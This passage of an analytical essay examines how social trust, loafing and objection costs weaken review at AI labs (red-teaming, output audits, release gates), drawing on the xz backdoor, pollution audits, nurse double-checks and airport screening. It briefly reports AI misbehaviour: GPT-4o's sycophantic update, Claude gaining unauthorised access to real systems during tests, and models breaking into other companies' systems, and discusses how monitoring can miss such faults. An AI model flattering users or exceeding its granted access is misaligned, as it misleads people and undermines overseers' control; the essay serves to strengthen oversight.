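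A second reviewer might not have stopped the attack. Jia Tan hid the harmful code in files that looked like test data. The instructions that activated it were in the release packages but not in the project's public code, so a reviewer who read every proposed change would never have seen them. To find them, someone would have had to compare the release packages with the public code, which ordinary code review doesn't involve.

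Collin was tired and under pressure from strangers, and a capable volunteer was offering to help. The attack needed both his trust in that volunteer and the lack of anyone else to share the work. A project with several active maintainers could have taken longer to promote a newcomer and kept somebody else in charge of releases.

This evidence concerns only trust between people. But Jia Tan needed more than two years to build a reputation through helpful patches, and a coding agent could now write such patches much faster. Open-source projects that promote contributors for useful work may have to ask for evidence of trustworthiness that is harder to fake.

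### Reviews that held

Companies and newspapers report failures much more readily than successes. If testers stop a faulty model, the public never uses it and the company has little reason to describe it. Suppose OpenAI's testers had felt uneasy about 20 updates, and the company had held back 12 and released eight, of which seven turned out well and one was sycophantic. Outsiders would hear about the sycophantic update but not the 12 that were held back. They might conclude that ignoring testers is usually disastrous, although in this example it led to trouble once in eight times.

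Hindsight adds to the problem, because the remark that GPT-4o felt slightly off looked like a warning once OpenAI knew what was wrong with the model. Before the launch, it may have sounded like many other remarks about tone that came to nothing.

The Opus 4.6 survey is partly an exception, because Anthropic published the first answers before anyone knew how the model would behave in use. Critics could object to the follow-up only because the company had disclosed it. A developer that asked five employees to reconsider their answers and published only the final count would attract no criticism, so the number of known cases is a poor guide to which companies review carelessly.

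Some successes become public. Clinton reported that a human gate at Anthropic caught an agent's request, although a company has an obvious interest in telling such a story. Freund's discovery also became public, but it was mostly luck that somebody so persistent noticed a half-second delay.

The people who write these accounts also influence which explanation seems best. A company can admit that it relied too much on user ratings without embarrassing any particular employee. It is much harder to write that a reviewer saw the problem and said nothing because a friend's project was late, and the company may not know it happened.

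## How the same pressures would act on red-teaming, output audits and approval gates

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish rules for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. Social trust, reciprocity and the social consequences of objecting all depend on who reviews whose work and who has the last word. The rules show both, but not how well the people involved know or like each other.

### Who reviews, and who can overrule them

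Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, the company's specialists assess the risks of its models and draft a Risk Report every three to six months. Colleagues look for weak methods and gaps in the evidence. Their comments go with the report to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide whether to go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust usually receive the same material after the decision. Their approval is necessary only when Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on competitors creating similar risks anyway.

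The company's Stress-Testing Team has been one source of this internal criticism. In the talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, the team's leader calls it a "second line of defense" that looks for holes in the work of those who run the tests and build the safeguards. The team also does research, such as studying models it has built to misbehave. Its members therefore know the subject well, but they are judging colleagues in their own field.

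That talk describes an earlier version of the policy. The current procedure for Risk Reports still requires internal feedback but doesn't name the team that must give it. The team still had a role in 2026. Anthropic let it read the passages cut from the public version of the *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, and planned to ask it whether the cuts were appropriate. The team had the same access for the report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. But its role now seems to be a matter of custom, so Anthropic could give the job to someone else without changing the policy.

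The Responsible Scaling Officer approves releases, interprets the policy and receives complaints that someone has broken it. An employee who thinks the officer wrongly approved a release would find it awkward to complain to the officer. Staff can instead complain anonymously or go to an executive who doesn't report to the officer, and at least one board member must be able to receive complaints about the officer. Anthropic's (2026) revised reporting policy, published in March, also lets employees ask informally about possible violations, which should be easier than accusing a colleague.

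OpenAI's main reviewer is its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group reads reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, judges the remaining risk and recommends whether to deploy. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called this framework the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks, so the group still formally had this role.

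The staff who supply the group with evidence have since moved. Goryachev (2026), in *OpenAI's IPO Push Dissolved Its Catastrophic-Risk Safety Team*, cites an August Financial Times report that OpenAI had folded its Preparedness team into other groups. That team had tested whether the company's models could help with biological or cyber attacks. If the testers now work for the people whose models they test, they probably find it harder to object, though a move to another safety group might change little.

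OpenAI's directors have a legal reason to take reviewers seriously. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), when California and Delaware allowed the company to restructure, they required its directors to consider only its mission in safety and security decisions. This requirement applies to the board, but managers make decisions before the board does.

Mowshowitz recalls Elon Musk saying that his company xAI had no safety department because everyone was responsible for safety. This arrangement seems to encourage social loafing, since people in the monitoring experiments checked less when they shared a task and nobody would assess their individual work.

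At both Anthropic and OpenAI, reviewers advise the executives who decide. Reviewers should find it easier to object when their objection alone can't stop a launch, but the objection may also achieve nothing. In the earlier illustration, Ruth's reading took two hours and gained 3.5 hours on average. If managers would overrule half of her objections, the gain would fall to 1.75 hours, less than the reading takes, and she would stop reading. Frequent overruling could therefore weaken inspection well before anyone became afraid to object. The size of this effect depends on how often executives overrule their reviewers, which outsiders can't see.

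### How the tasks differ from code review

The table compares typical cases. Apart from the figures from particular cases, the entries are rough judgements.

| | Code review | Red-teaming | Output audit | Approval gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the reviewer know the colleague responsible? | Usually | Knows the team that built the safeguards | Often not, but may know who labelled the output first | Yes, both the report's writers and the people who want to launch |
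| What counts as a find? | A fault in the change | An attack that makes the model misbehave | An output that fails the standard | A risk that is too high, or evidence that is too weak |
| How common are real faults? | 2.8% of reviewed LibreOffice changes introduced a known bug | Depends on how long and how cleverly people search | From common to a few in 100,000 | Unknown, because there are few launches |
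| How soon does a missed fault come to light? | When it causes trouble and somebody traces it | When somebody else finds the attack | Seven months later in one case at Anthropic | Within days for GPT-4o's flattery; perhaps never for other faults |
| Who bears the objection cost? | The reviewer, with one author | Mostly the person who insists on a repair | An auditor who contradicts a colleague's label | The approver, with everybody waiting to launch |

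Approval gates are the most like code review, because the approver knows whose work is at stake and disappoints people by refusing it. Red-teaming is the least like it. In an output audit, no one has Marta's role, and the colleague who matters most may be the previous auditor, who has the same role as Jonas.

The comparison also suggests that habituation is most likely in output audits. An auditor who passes 99 outputs in a row has the same reason to relax as a reviewer of clean code. A red-teamer can become discouraged after 99 failed attacks, but is unlikely to mistake the next failure for a success, because the model either misbehaves or it doesn't. Launch decisions are probably too rare for habituation, though an executive who has approved every launch so far may come to expect reassuring reports.

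### Red-teamers who know the same tricks

Ruth gets only trouble for finding a fault in Marta's work, but a red-teamer's job is to find faults, which should remove much of the social deterrent to reporting them. The deterrent can return when the tester has to say how serious a fault is, or insists on a repair that would delay a launch. If social trust weakens red-teaming, the effect is therefore more likely to appear in severity ratings and unrepaired faults than in the number of attacks people report.

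A greater danger is that testers learn from each other and search the same places. Suppose a model has 100 weaknesses, and two teams each find 40 of them. If the teams work independently, their finds should overlap by about 16, for a total of about 64 different weaknesses. If they share methods and their finds overlap by 32, the total is only 48.

Sharing methods also makes the search look more complete than it is. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching two samples and counting how many animals appear in both. A company could estimate its total number of weaknesses the same way, by multiplying the two teams' counts and dividing by the number of weaknesses both found. For the independent teams, this gives 40 × 40 / 16 = 100, the true number. For the teams that share methods, it gives 40 × 40 / 32 = 50, so the company would believe it had found 96% of the weaknesses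 when it had found 48%. This can happen without laziness or friendship, and teaching a new tester what has worked before is normally good practice.

Red-teamers may also stop when they reach an agreed standard. In February 2026, Anthropic set itself the goal of building an internal method at least as good at finding ways around its safeguards as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for such finds. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company built an automated system and compared it with bounties it ran against its biological weapons filters from April to September. It declared the goal complete in October and removed it from its list.

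This standard was demanding because the bounty had hundreds of participants, and Anthropic meant it as a step towards resisting stronger attackers. The outsiders also gave the company a comparison that didn't depend on its own staff's habits. But matching their total doesn't show how many weaknesses remain, and the overlap between the two sets of findings would be better evidence of that. Automated attacks aren't affected by a wish to please colleagues, except through the people who choose the targets and judge the results. Relying too heavily on an automated attacker would be automation bias.

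Recent evidence on red-teamers' working conditions, such as the hurried testing of Opus 4.6, concerns time and scope more than relations between colleagues. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports a briefing by Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI. Chan thought too little red-teaming was potentially a factor in some recent incidents in which models broke into other companies' systems, though he did not point to a specific case. He also suggested that published tests may not reflect how companies use models internally, where key safeguards may be switched off. Even a red team of strangers would miss this difference if it tested only the public version.

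### Auditors who see the first label

Suppose Jonas audits a chatbot's answers and marks each one pass or fail. Ruth then checks the same answers and can see his marks. If he failed an answer, she has something specific to check, especially if he explained why. She knows only that he saw no problem in the answers he passed, and she has to contradict him to mark a fault in one.

The closest evidence comes from Cymek's image search experiment, where people saw a supposed partner's marks, and an experiment by Spadini and colleagues, where programmers saw an earlier reviewer's comment. Neither involved AI outputs, but they suggest that an earlier auditor's explained criticisms would help Ruth more than passes without explanation. They also suggest that visible labels might first reduce false alarms, which a company could mistake for better judgement.

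Audits add a measurement problem, because companies may use agreement between auditors as a sign of quality, and copying can raise agreement while reducing the number of faults found. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are faulty, and Jonas and Ruth each find 70% of the faults and raise no false alarms. If they work independently, they agree on 97.9% of the answers and together find 91% of the faults. If Ruth copies Jonas's label on half of the answers, they agree on almost 99% but together find only about 80% of the faults.

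If the first label came from a model, Ruth's copying would be automation bias instead of social trust. The same bias could affect audits of automated approvals. Anthropic logs Claude's reasoning for each approval, and the people who audit the sample may follow that reasoning as they would a colleague's explanation if they read it before the code.

Auditors have little choice but to rely on a machine to find rare faults. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 records of tests in which Claude might have had unintended internet access. The search found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. If each incident took up one record, a person reading a random sample of 1,000 records would have had about a 2% chance of seeing at least one incident. They would have had to read about 89,000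 records for a 95% chance.

The search also missed a set of records, because the company wanted to disclose the incidents quickly and used an AI agent to find the relevant records. Staff found the missing set in August while gathering material to share with METR. It contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million flagged by the initial scan. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe. At one minute per record, one person would need about 77 working years to read those 9.2 million.

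The company missed the fourth incident because of how it chose which records to search, and it found the gap while preparing for an outside reviewer. There is no sign that friendship between auditors delayed the discovery. Mowshowitz points out that the company hadn't noticed the first three incidents either until events at OpenAI prompted it to look back. The wider search gives some reassurance, but it depends on Claude recognising the faults of other Claude models. After a similar incident, investigators used AI tools to examine the records of OpenAI's agents, and Chan called those tools "super, super unreliable".

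### Approvers who read summaries

Ruth can check Marta's description against the billing code, but Anthropic's chief executive can't repeat months of tests, so he has to rely on what specialists write and what their colleagues say about it. Social trust is unavoidable at this gate, so it matters whether anyone between the tests and the decision has compared the summary with the evidence.

METR caught the miscount in Anthropic's staff survey because it could read summaries of the follow-up conversations as well as the final figure. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) raised no issues with how Anthropic presented its evidence, assuming the company made the corrections METR expected.

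Outside reviewers can depend on insiders' summaries too. When METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave it a draft of the Stress-Testing Team's own review and five passages missing from the public version. The draft may have helped METR notice weaknesses it would otherwise have missed, as Jonas's comments might help Ruth. But if the two reviews then agreed, that was weaker evidence than agreement between two independent reviews would have been.

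METR had access to even less material in October 2026. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on the internal version of Anthropic's August report, and they called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic checked the review and could veto its publication, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the checks. They could criticise the company's reasoning, but they could hardly discover a problem that its staff had left out of the report.

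A company can preserve disagreements from a review by publishing them. In 2025, Anthropic published its pilot report on sabotage risk together with reviews by the Stress-Testing Team and METR. The report's writers didn't accept every criticism and thought more time for discussion could have settled some of the disagreements, but they published without waiting for consensus. Decision-makers who read such reviews can see the reasons behind an objection, which a count of approvals would hide.

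For the August 2026 report, Anthropic also asked Claude for a review. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company gave an instance of its Mythos 5 model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented or omitted what the company knew. After 24 minutes, Claude called the section candid and largely faithful, but made three criticisms, including that part of it was "more reassuring than the full record". Anthropic published all three. Claude could compare the summary with far more of the record than an executive has time to read. It also acknowledged its conflict of interest as a Claude model reviewing an assessment of Claude models. Anyone who trusted its verdict would need separate evidence that it reports such omissions reliably.

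Anthropic shows the unredacted reports to at least 200 employees, any of whom might notice something missing. If each of 200 employees independently had a 1% chance of noticing a given problem and speaking up, there would be an 87% chance that at least one would do so. But their chances are unlikely to be independent, because most of them may trust the same experts, and each may assume that somebody better placed has already checked.

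Anthropic's policy also provides for roughly annual outside reviews, which check whether the company followed its own procedures but not whether its decisions were right. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that outside evaluation can become a "checkbox exercise" unless companies have to fix what it finds and everyone knows who is responsible. The article also describes proposals to place outside evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic's chief executive wants them to have "employee-like access", and OpenAI supports a bill that would require companies to embed them. Such evaluators could see the evidence behind a summary, but over time they would come to have colleagues they might not want to disappoint.

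Anthropic's minimum conflict-of-interest standard for outside reviewers bars them and their superiors from having relatives, partners or housemates at the company, or a financial interest in it. The standard doesn't mention friends or former teammates, the relationships most like Ruth's with Marta.

### Objections to the comparison

Reviewers can't trade favours with a model, because it doesn't remember who approved its last answer or take offence at a harsh review. This mostly removes the problem of reciprocity from an automated red-team test, or from an audit of random outputs that no particular colleague produced. Reciprocity can still influence an approval gate, where approval is a favour to the people who built the model and want to launch it. Removing reciprocity also doesn't protect against habituation or automation bias. In Anthropic's test of permission requests, testers had no colleague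 to please and still approved most of the dangerous commands.

Safety staff are also likely to be unusually sceptical, since companies hire them to look for problems. In the earlier arithmetic, scepticism gives a reviewer more reason to read. If Ruth thinks 10% of changes have a serious fault, instead of 5%, a careful reading is worth seven hours to her rather than 3.5. The reading takes two hours, so she would still do it if objecting harmed her as much as losing 70 hours, or if she trusted Jonas to catch 70% of the faults. But sceptics can also read less because they trust each other's scepticism. If Ruth works with two sceptics, each of whom she trusts to catch 70% of the faults, and their misses are independent, the chance that both miss a fault is 9%. Her own reading is then worth about 38 minutes to her, so she leaves it to them.

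Hiring people who are good at doubting a model also doesn't guarantee that they can prevail over colleagues who want to release it, as the GPT-4o launch showed.

The objection that close teams may speak up more readily is harder to answer, because the laboratory experiments hardly tested the effects of long acquaintance. The experiment by Chiang and colleagues gives only a mixed hint. Groups correctly overruled the algorithm less often than individuals did, but were more confident when they did so.

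Whether closeness helps depends on whether reviewers more often keep quiet about faults or fail to look for them. Suppose Ruth thinks she would lose 30 hours by objecting among strangers, and she doesn't rely on anyone else to find the fault. At the original 5% fault rate, reading brings her 2.45 hours, so she reads. On a close team, she loses nothing by objecting, but she trusts Jonas to catch half of the faults. Reading now brings her 1.75 hours, so she skips it. She would speak up if she saw a problem, but she is less likely to see one. A company whose reviewers find faults and keep quiet should therefore want closer teams, while one whose reviewers don't look might do better with more distance.

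Finally, people probably try harder when reviewing launches than pull requests, because launches matter more. If stopping a fault is worth 10,000 hours to an approver, even a small chance of finding one justifies days of reading. Neither the staff survey nor the GPT-4o launch seems to show a lack of effort. The findings on loafing therefore probably apply less to approval gates than to routine audits, but approvers' reliance on the same summaries remains a problem.

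### Predictions that a company could test

A company could check much of this against its existing records, though some of the tests below also require reviewing old decisions again.

- **Shared methods:** Red teams that exchange notes will have more finds in common than teams that don't. After two such teams have finished, a third team from outside will find more new weaknesses than a third one from inside.
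- **Agreed targets:** The rate of new finds will drop soon after an internal team meets its target, while outsiders' rate stays about the same. If both fall together, the weaknesses are probably running out.
- **Severity:** Red-teamers will rate a fault as less serious when they have worked closely with the people who must repair it. An outsider who doesn't know who found the fault can rate it again for comparison.
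- **Visible labels:** Second auditors will overturn fewer wrong passes when they can see the first label. The gap will be wider late in a shift if tiredness adds to it, and it should appear with labels from both colleagues and models, though not necessarily to the same extent.
- **Summaries:** Some specific concerns in testers' original notes will be missing or milder in the report that reaches the decision-makers. More will disappear when the launch date is close. A fair test would count only concerns that still seemed valid to someone who read the notes without knowing what the company decided.
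- **Overruling:** Reviewers will raise fewer objections, and open fewer of the underlying files, in the months after executives overrule them.

The last prediction needs the most careful comparison, because when executives overrule reviewers who object too often, the reviewers might object less either because they have given up or because they have learned to judge risks better. A company could distinguish these explanations by looking at the files the reviewers open. Reviewers who have learned better judgement should still examine the evidence before deciding not to object, while those who have given up will have less reason to.

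## Tests of procedures meant to keep reviewers independent

In the earlier illustration, Ruth reads a change when p·d·(m·B − s) is greater than c. Here p is the chance of a serious fault, d is her chance of finding it, m is the chance that nobody else will, B is the value of stopping it, s is what she loses by objecting, and c is the effort of reading. Telling her to be independent changes none of these quantities, and a procedure has to change at least one of them to affect how she reviews.

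Researchers have tested procedures for keeping reviewers independent mostly on factory auditors, nurses and airport screeners. Those tests concern trust between people, or just attention, and none involved trust in an AI.

### Auditors whom the factories could not choose

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting factories to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm, which measures their air and water pollution on three visits. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. A proper audit of a typical factory cost roughly 40,000 rupees, but factories paid about 24,000 on average, which suggests that some auditors reported measurements they had never taken.

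Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system for two years. Of 473 factories, they randomly placed 233 under new rules and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
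- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some factories under the old rules. Auditors there had reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but the repeat readings showed that 59% did. The auditors had reported 73% of factories as just below the limit, compared with 19% in the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a factory within the limit.

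The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%, but auditors still placed 39% of factories just below the particulate limit when the true share was 14%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more pollution at the factories under the new rules, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

Factories under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear because the regulator saves its harshest penalties for extreme violations. The share of readings within the limits hardly rose. A research summary by Duflo and colleagues reports that pollution fell by 28% and that Gujarat officially adopted the reforms in January 2015. The researchers tentatively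 estimated that the new system cost $1,300 per factory and brought benefits worth $7,300.

### Which part of the Gujarat reform worked

The researchers tested the four parts as one package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed, though two results offer clues. Reported pollution at factories under the new rules had been falling, but it jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the accuracy bonus began. Auditors whose work the colleges had recently checked also became more accurate at factories under the old rules, perhaps because they realised they could be checked there too.

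Higher pay alone probably wouldn't have been enough. Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the work properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than skipping it, while the new fee was only 21,000 rupees higher than the old one. An auditor who expected no checks could have kept the extra money and invented the readings as before. The checks would also have been weaker without random assignment, because a reputation for leniency would still have brought in customers.

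In terms of Ruth's decision, random assignment and central pay lowered s, because honest auditors no longer lost customers. The repeat readings and the bonus raised B by giving auditors a reason to be accurate. The higher fee covered c.

The reform removed a financial conflict of interest. Nothing suggests that Gujarat's auditors filed false reports because they liked the factory owners, and Marta doesn't pay Ruth for her approval. The results are therefore weak evidence about colleagues but much better evidence about outside evaluators whom an AI company selects and can replace. A public body could instead assign an evaluator to each new model, pay them a fixed fee from a pool funded by all the companies, and have another evaluator repeat one test in five.

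Paying evaluators centrally would still leave them dependent on the company for access. When METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, Anthropic supplied the internal material and could veto publication. An evaluator may worry that a harsh review will mean less access next time, even if the company has never threatened this. A public body that controls assignments would also need the power to guarantee access. Random assignment would do little to keep evaluators independent if only three organisations could do the work, because each would expect to review the same company again soon.

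Repeating reviews within a company also takes a lot of time. If Ruth reviews 500 changes a year and a full inspection takes two hours, repeating 20% of her reviews would take 200 hours, and repeating 5% would take 50. These inspections would show Ruth what she had missed, the kind of individual feedback that reduced loafing in the monitoring experiments. But the inspections could stop working over time. Duflo and colleagues warn that the people who repeat the readings might begin to collude with the auditors, and two years was too short to find out.

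### Double-checking medicines

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. In an independent double-check, each nurse verifies the drug, dose and patient without hearing what the other found. If the first nurse says "this is five milligrams" and the second agrees, researchers call the check primed, because the second nurse starts from the first one's answer. Marta primes Ruth's review in the same way if she explains the code before Ruth reads it.

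*Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026) describes how rarely nurses check doses independently. Westbrook's team watched 298 nurses give more than 5,100 doses to children at an Australian hospital. The hospital's policy required independent double-checks for 3,563 of those doses, but the nurses did independent checks for 36 (1%) and primed checks for 92.5%. The observers counted 72 errors per 100 doses when two nurses had checked and 71 when they hadn't.

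That is weaker evidence against double-checking than it seems, because nurses skipped or cut short the required check for only 231 doses, and not at random. After adjusting for other differences, the researchers couldn't rule out a drop of about a third in the odds of an error or a rise of about a fifth. Nurses also double-checked 416 doses that didn't require it, and made 29 errors per 100 of those doses, compared with 37 per 100 for similar medicines they checked alone. The nurses who double-checked may have asked for help when they were unsure, or may have been more careful in general.

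*Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies of why nurses skip the second check or do it badly. Often no second nurse was free, someone interrupted, or the medication room was crowded. Some nurses skipped a check when they felt confident in their own accuracy and their colleagues', which is social trust. The review also cites evidence that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior's work, which is an objection cost. Reminders, training and barcode systems got more nurses to perform the check, but a second check can still be primed even when it is recorded.

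Westbrook's team then ran a trial that enforced independence. In 41 simulated sessions, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals prepared medicines with planted errors, sometimes checking alone and sometimes in independent pairs. The last column, calculated for comparison, gives the share of errors that two nurses would find if each did as well as a nurse alone and their misses were independent.

| Nurses | Errors found alone | Errors found in pairs | Expected from two independent checks |
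|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% | 89% |
| Under five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | 93% |
| More experienced | 63.2% | 82.5% | 86% |

The pairs achieved about half of the possible gain. Experienced nurses achieved most of it. Less experienced nurses achieved none, though their apparent decline could be due to chance. They found 26% more errors when checking alone than when checking first in a pair. Separating the two checks stops one nurse's answer from misleading the other, but each still knows that a colleague is checking too. In Ruth's case, separate checking makes her misses less like Jonas's but doesn't raise m, so she can still leave the work to him.

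Westbrook wants to end mandatory double-checks, and writes that nurses were 10% less likely to detect planted errors in pairs than alone. That figure seems to describe only the first nurse in each pair, because the pairs as a whole found more errors than nurses working alone. Her argument about the time that double-checks take is stronger. Independent checking added about five minutes for each set of medicines, and at the Australian hospital the second nurse spent about 107 hours on every 1,000 doses.

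*A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) found that double-checking helped nurses catch errors in a simulation, but they still missed many. Seven of 21 pairs required to double-check identified errors, compared with two of 22 pairs not required to, a difference that could be due to chance. In some pairs, the second nurse wrongly reassured a colleague who had voiced a concern. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 13 studies and found too little evidence to say that two nurses do better than one.

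A children's intensive care unit in the United States stopped requiring double-checks for high-risk medicines. According to Westbrook, errors, deaths and lengths of stay did not increase among 4,417 children over 40 months. This is reassuring only if the unit could still detect the errors a second nurse would have caught. A stronger test is under way in Britain. NIHR (2025), a public funder of health research, is supporting a five-year programme on safe single-checking that includes a trial across groups of hospital staff and patients.

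In code review, an independent check would hide Jonas's approval until Ruth has recorded her own verdict. She would also read the code before reading Marta's explanation or the agent's summary. That would raise c, because she would have to work out the purpose of the change herself. She could see Jonas's comments afterwards, since an earlier comment can remind a reviewer of a kind of fault she tends to forget. An output audit could hide the first auditor's labels in the same way, and members of a release committee could write their verdicts before they meet. Hiding authors' names would help less, because teammates usually recognise each other's work.

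The nursing results also suggest using second checks selectively. If a company requires two approvals for everything, reviewers may be too busy to check anything independently. It could instead require an independent second reading for code that handles payments and let reviewers ask for one on other code.

### Planting known faults

For more than twenty years, airports have used software that adds stored X-ray images of guns, knives or bombs to the images of passengers' bags. If the screener presses a button to report the threat, the system reveals at once that it was planted, and the screener examines the bag again without it. Real bombs are so rare that screeners could work for years without seeing one, and people are worse at finding things they rarely see. With planted images, screeners see threats more often, and airports can measure how many each screener misses.

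Companies that pay people to label data use the same idea when they mix in items whose correct labels they already know.

Planted faults are useful only if a person who finds them also tends to find real ones. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) examined about 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners saw at a European airport over four years. Screeners who found more of these images also did better in nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. An earlier study that the paper cites found a moderate link in one set of data and none in another, so the score on planted images is an imperfect guide to any one person's work.

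A score based on a few faults is also mostly luck. Buser and colleagues measured this by reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. About 100 planted images gave a reliability of 0.7, provided screeners missed more than a tenth of them on average. That is enough for a rough first indication. Decisions with consequences for a person need at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has reliability

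k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r).

By this formula, a reliability of 0.8 requires about 170 planted images, and 0.9 requires nearly 390. The airport's screeners each saw more than 1,600 on average, so the airport could score them individually. Ruth's company couldn't do the same, because if it planted faults in 2.9% of changes, the airport's rate, she would need to review about 3,450 changes to see 100 planted faults. That would take about seven years at 500 reviews a year.

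The company could still measure a whole team's average detection rate. Thirty reviewers like Ruth would together encounter about 435 planted faults a year, enough to estimate that rate to within about four percentage points. The company could then notice if detection fell from 70% to 60% after the team began reviewing an agent's code, but it would not have enough data to decide which of the thirty reviewers deserves a bonus.

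Planting faults also raises p, but this affects Ruth only if she cares about finding them, since catching a planted fault saves customers no trouble. When she trusts Marta's work, as in the earlier example, reading a change takes 0.6 hours more than it is worth to her. If the company plants faults in 2.9% of changes, each one she catches has to be worth about 30 hours to her for reading to be worthwhile. Airports create that incentive by requiring extra training for low scorers, and some add rewards or penalties. Curiosity or professional pride might motivate Ruth, especially if she learns the result immediately.

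Reviewers can exploit a score that counts only the planted faults they catch. Suppose Jonas catches 70% of planted faults and objects to 5% of sound changes, while Priya catches 95% by objecting to nearly everything. Such a score would rank Priya first and encourage everyone to raise trivial objections. A company should also count objections to changes it knows to be sound. Airports can measure false alarms in a similar way by showing screeners complete stored images, some of which can be harmless.

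Planted faults can also become recognisable. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), screeners judged that about a third of the planted images looked artificial or showed an unlikely situation. A bomb might seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, or lie at an odd angle when everything else in the tray lay flat. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger tested how much these clues help. They showed 83 professional screeners 600 such images mixed with harmless ones.

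Odd angles made threats easier to find, but objects that passed through each other did not. Odd angles appeared in about one image in six. The researchers estimate that without them, the airport's screeners would have missed 12.8% of planted threats instead of 11.7%, so the odd angles made screeners look only slightly better than they were. Both flaws were much more common among loose items in a tray than inside bags, so Riz à Porta and colleagues recommend planting threats in moderately full bags.

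Reviewers of AI-written code might learn to recognise planted faults more quickly, because a fault a colleague adds by hand may not match the agent's style, and a reviewer can compare a suspicious line with the rest of the file. The best faults to plant would probably be ones the same agent had made and somebody had since found. The company would also have to remove each planted fault whatever the reviewer decided, and tell the reviewer about it soon afterwards. Otherwise it might release the fault to customers, or Ruth might blame Marta for it.

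Output audits are the easiest place to start, because a company can insert answers that a panel of experts has already rejected. To test red-teaming, its staff could train a known weakness into a test copy of a model and see whether the red team finds it. An approval gate handles too few launches for a company to measure a detection rate, so it could instead run a rehearsal in which reviewers receive an old risk report with one figure altered.

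### Rotating reviewers

A company can also rotate reviewers before they get used to one another or to one agent. This is meant to raise p, because reviewers haven't built up trust in the author, and to lower s, because they have less of a relationship to protect. Yu and colleagues propose rotation for AI-written code so that nobody reviews too large a share of an agent's changes, but they haven't tested it.

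The Gujarat experiment offers little support for rotation. The old system already barred an audit firm from auditing the same factory more than three years in a row, and auditors still filed false reports. Reporting might have been even worse without rotation, but rotation didn't overcome auditors' wish to be hired by the next factory. In the United States, three former heads of the financial regulator argued for compulsory rotation of company auditors before Congress reformed the rules in 2002, but the proposal failed.

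Rotation within a small team may do little to prevent reciprocity. In the earlier example, two colleagues had a selfish reason to keep trading easy approvals if the chance of another exchange was at least 25%. Suppose Ruth and Marta review each other's work every week, and there is a 1% chance each week that one of them leaves. The chance of another exchange is then 99%. If rotation pairs them only every tenth week, it is still about 90%. It falls below 25% only if they are paired less than once every two and a half years. People may in practice forget a favour within ten weeks, but ten teammates who rotate still know each other. A large random queue, like the one for readability reviews at Google, comes closer to pairing strangers.

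The main drawback of rotation is the loss of expertise. Someone new to the billing software might have a d of 0.5 instead of 0.7, and need three hours to read a change instead of two. At the original fault rate of 5%, the review would be worth 2.5 hours to that person but take 3, so the newcomer would be better off skipping it even without any misplaced trust in Marta. Duflo and colleagues make a similar point about financial auditors, who need time to learn a client's books, and suggest assigning them for longer than a year.

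A company could keep most of the expertise by rotating only one of two reviewers. For example, one reviewer might stay with the billing software for two years while the other is replaced every three months. In a red team, a newcomer who doesn't know the usual methods can be useful because they may search somewhere else. At an approval gate, rotating the people who criticise the risk report would be easier than rotating the chief executive.

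Rotation can also mean short shifts. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, screeners usually moved to another position after about 20 minutes at the X-ray images. Short shifts address tiredness, and they could suit output audits, where an auditor may approve dozens of answers in a row. They would not remove obligations between colleagues, and they would suit code review badly because a reviewer may need 20 minutes just to understand the change.

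### Inspecting long runs of approvals

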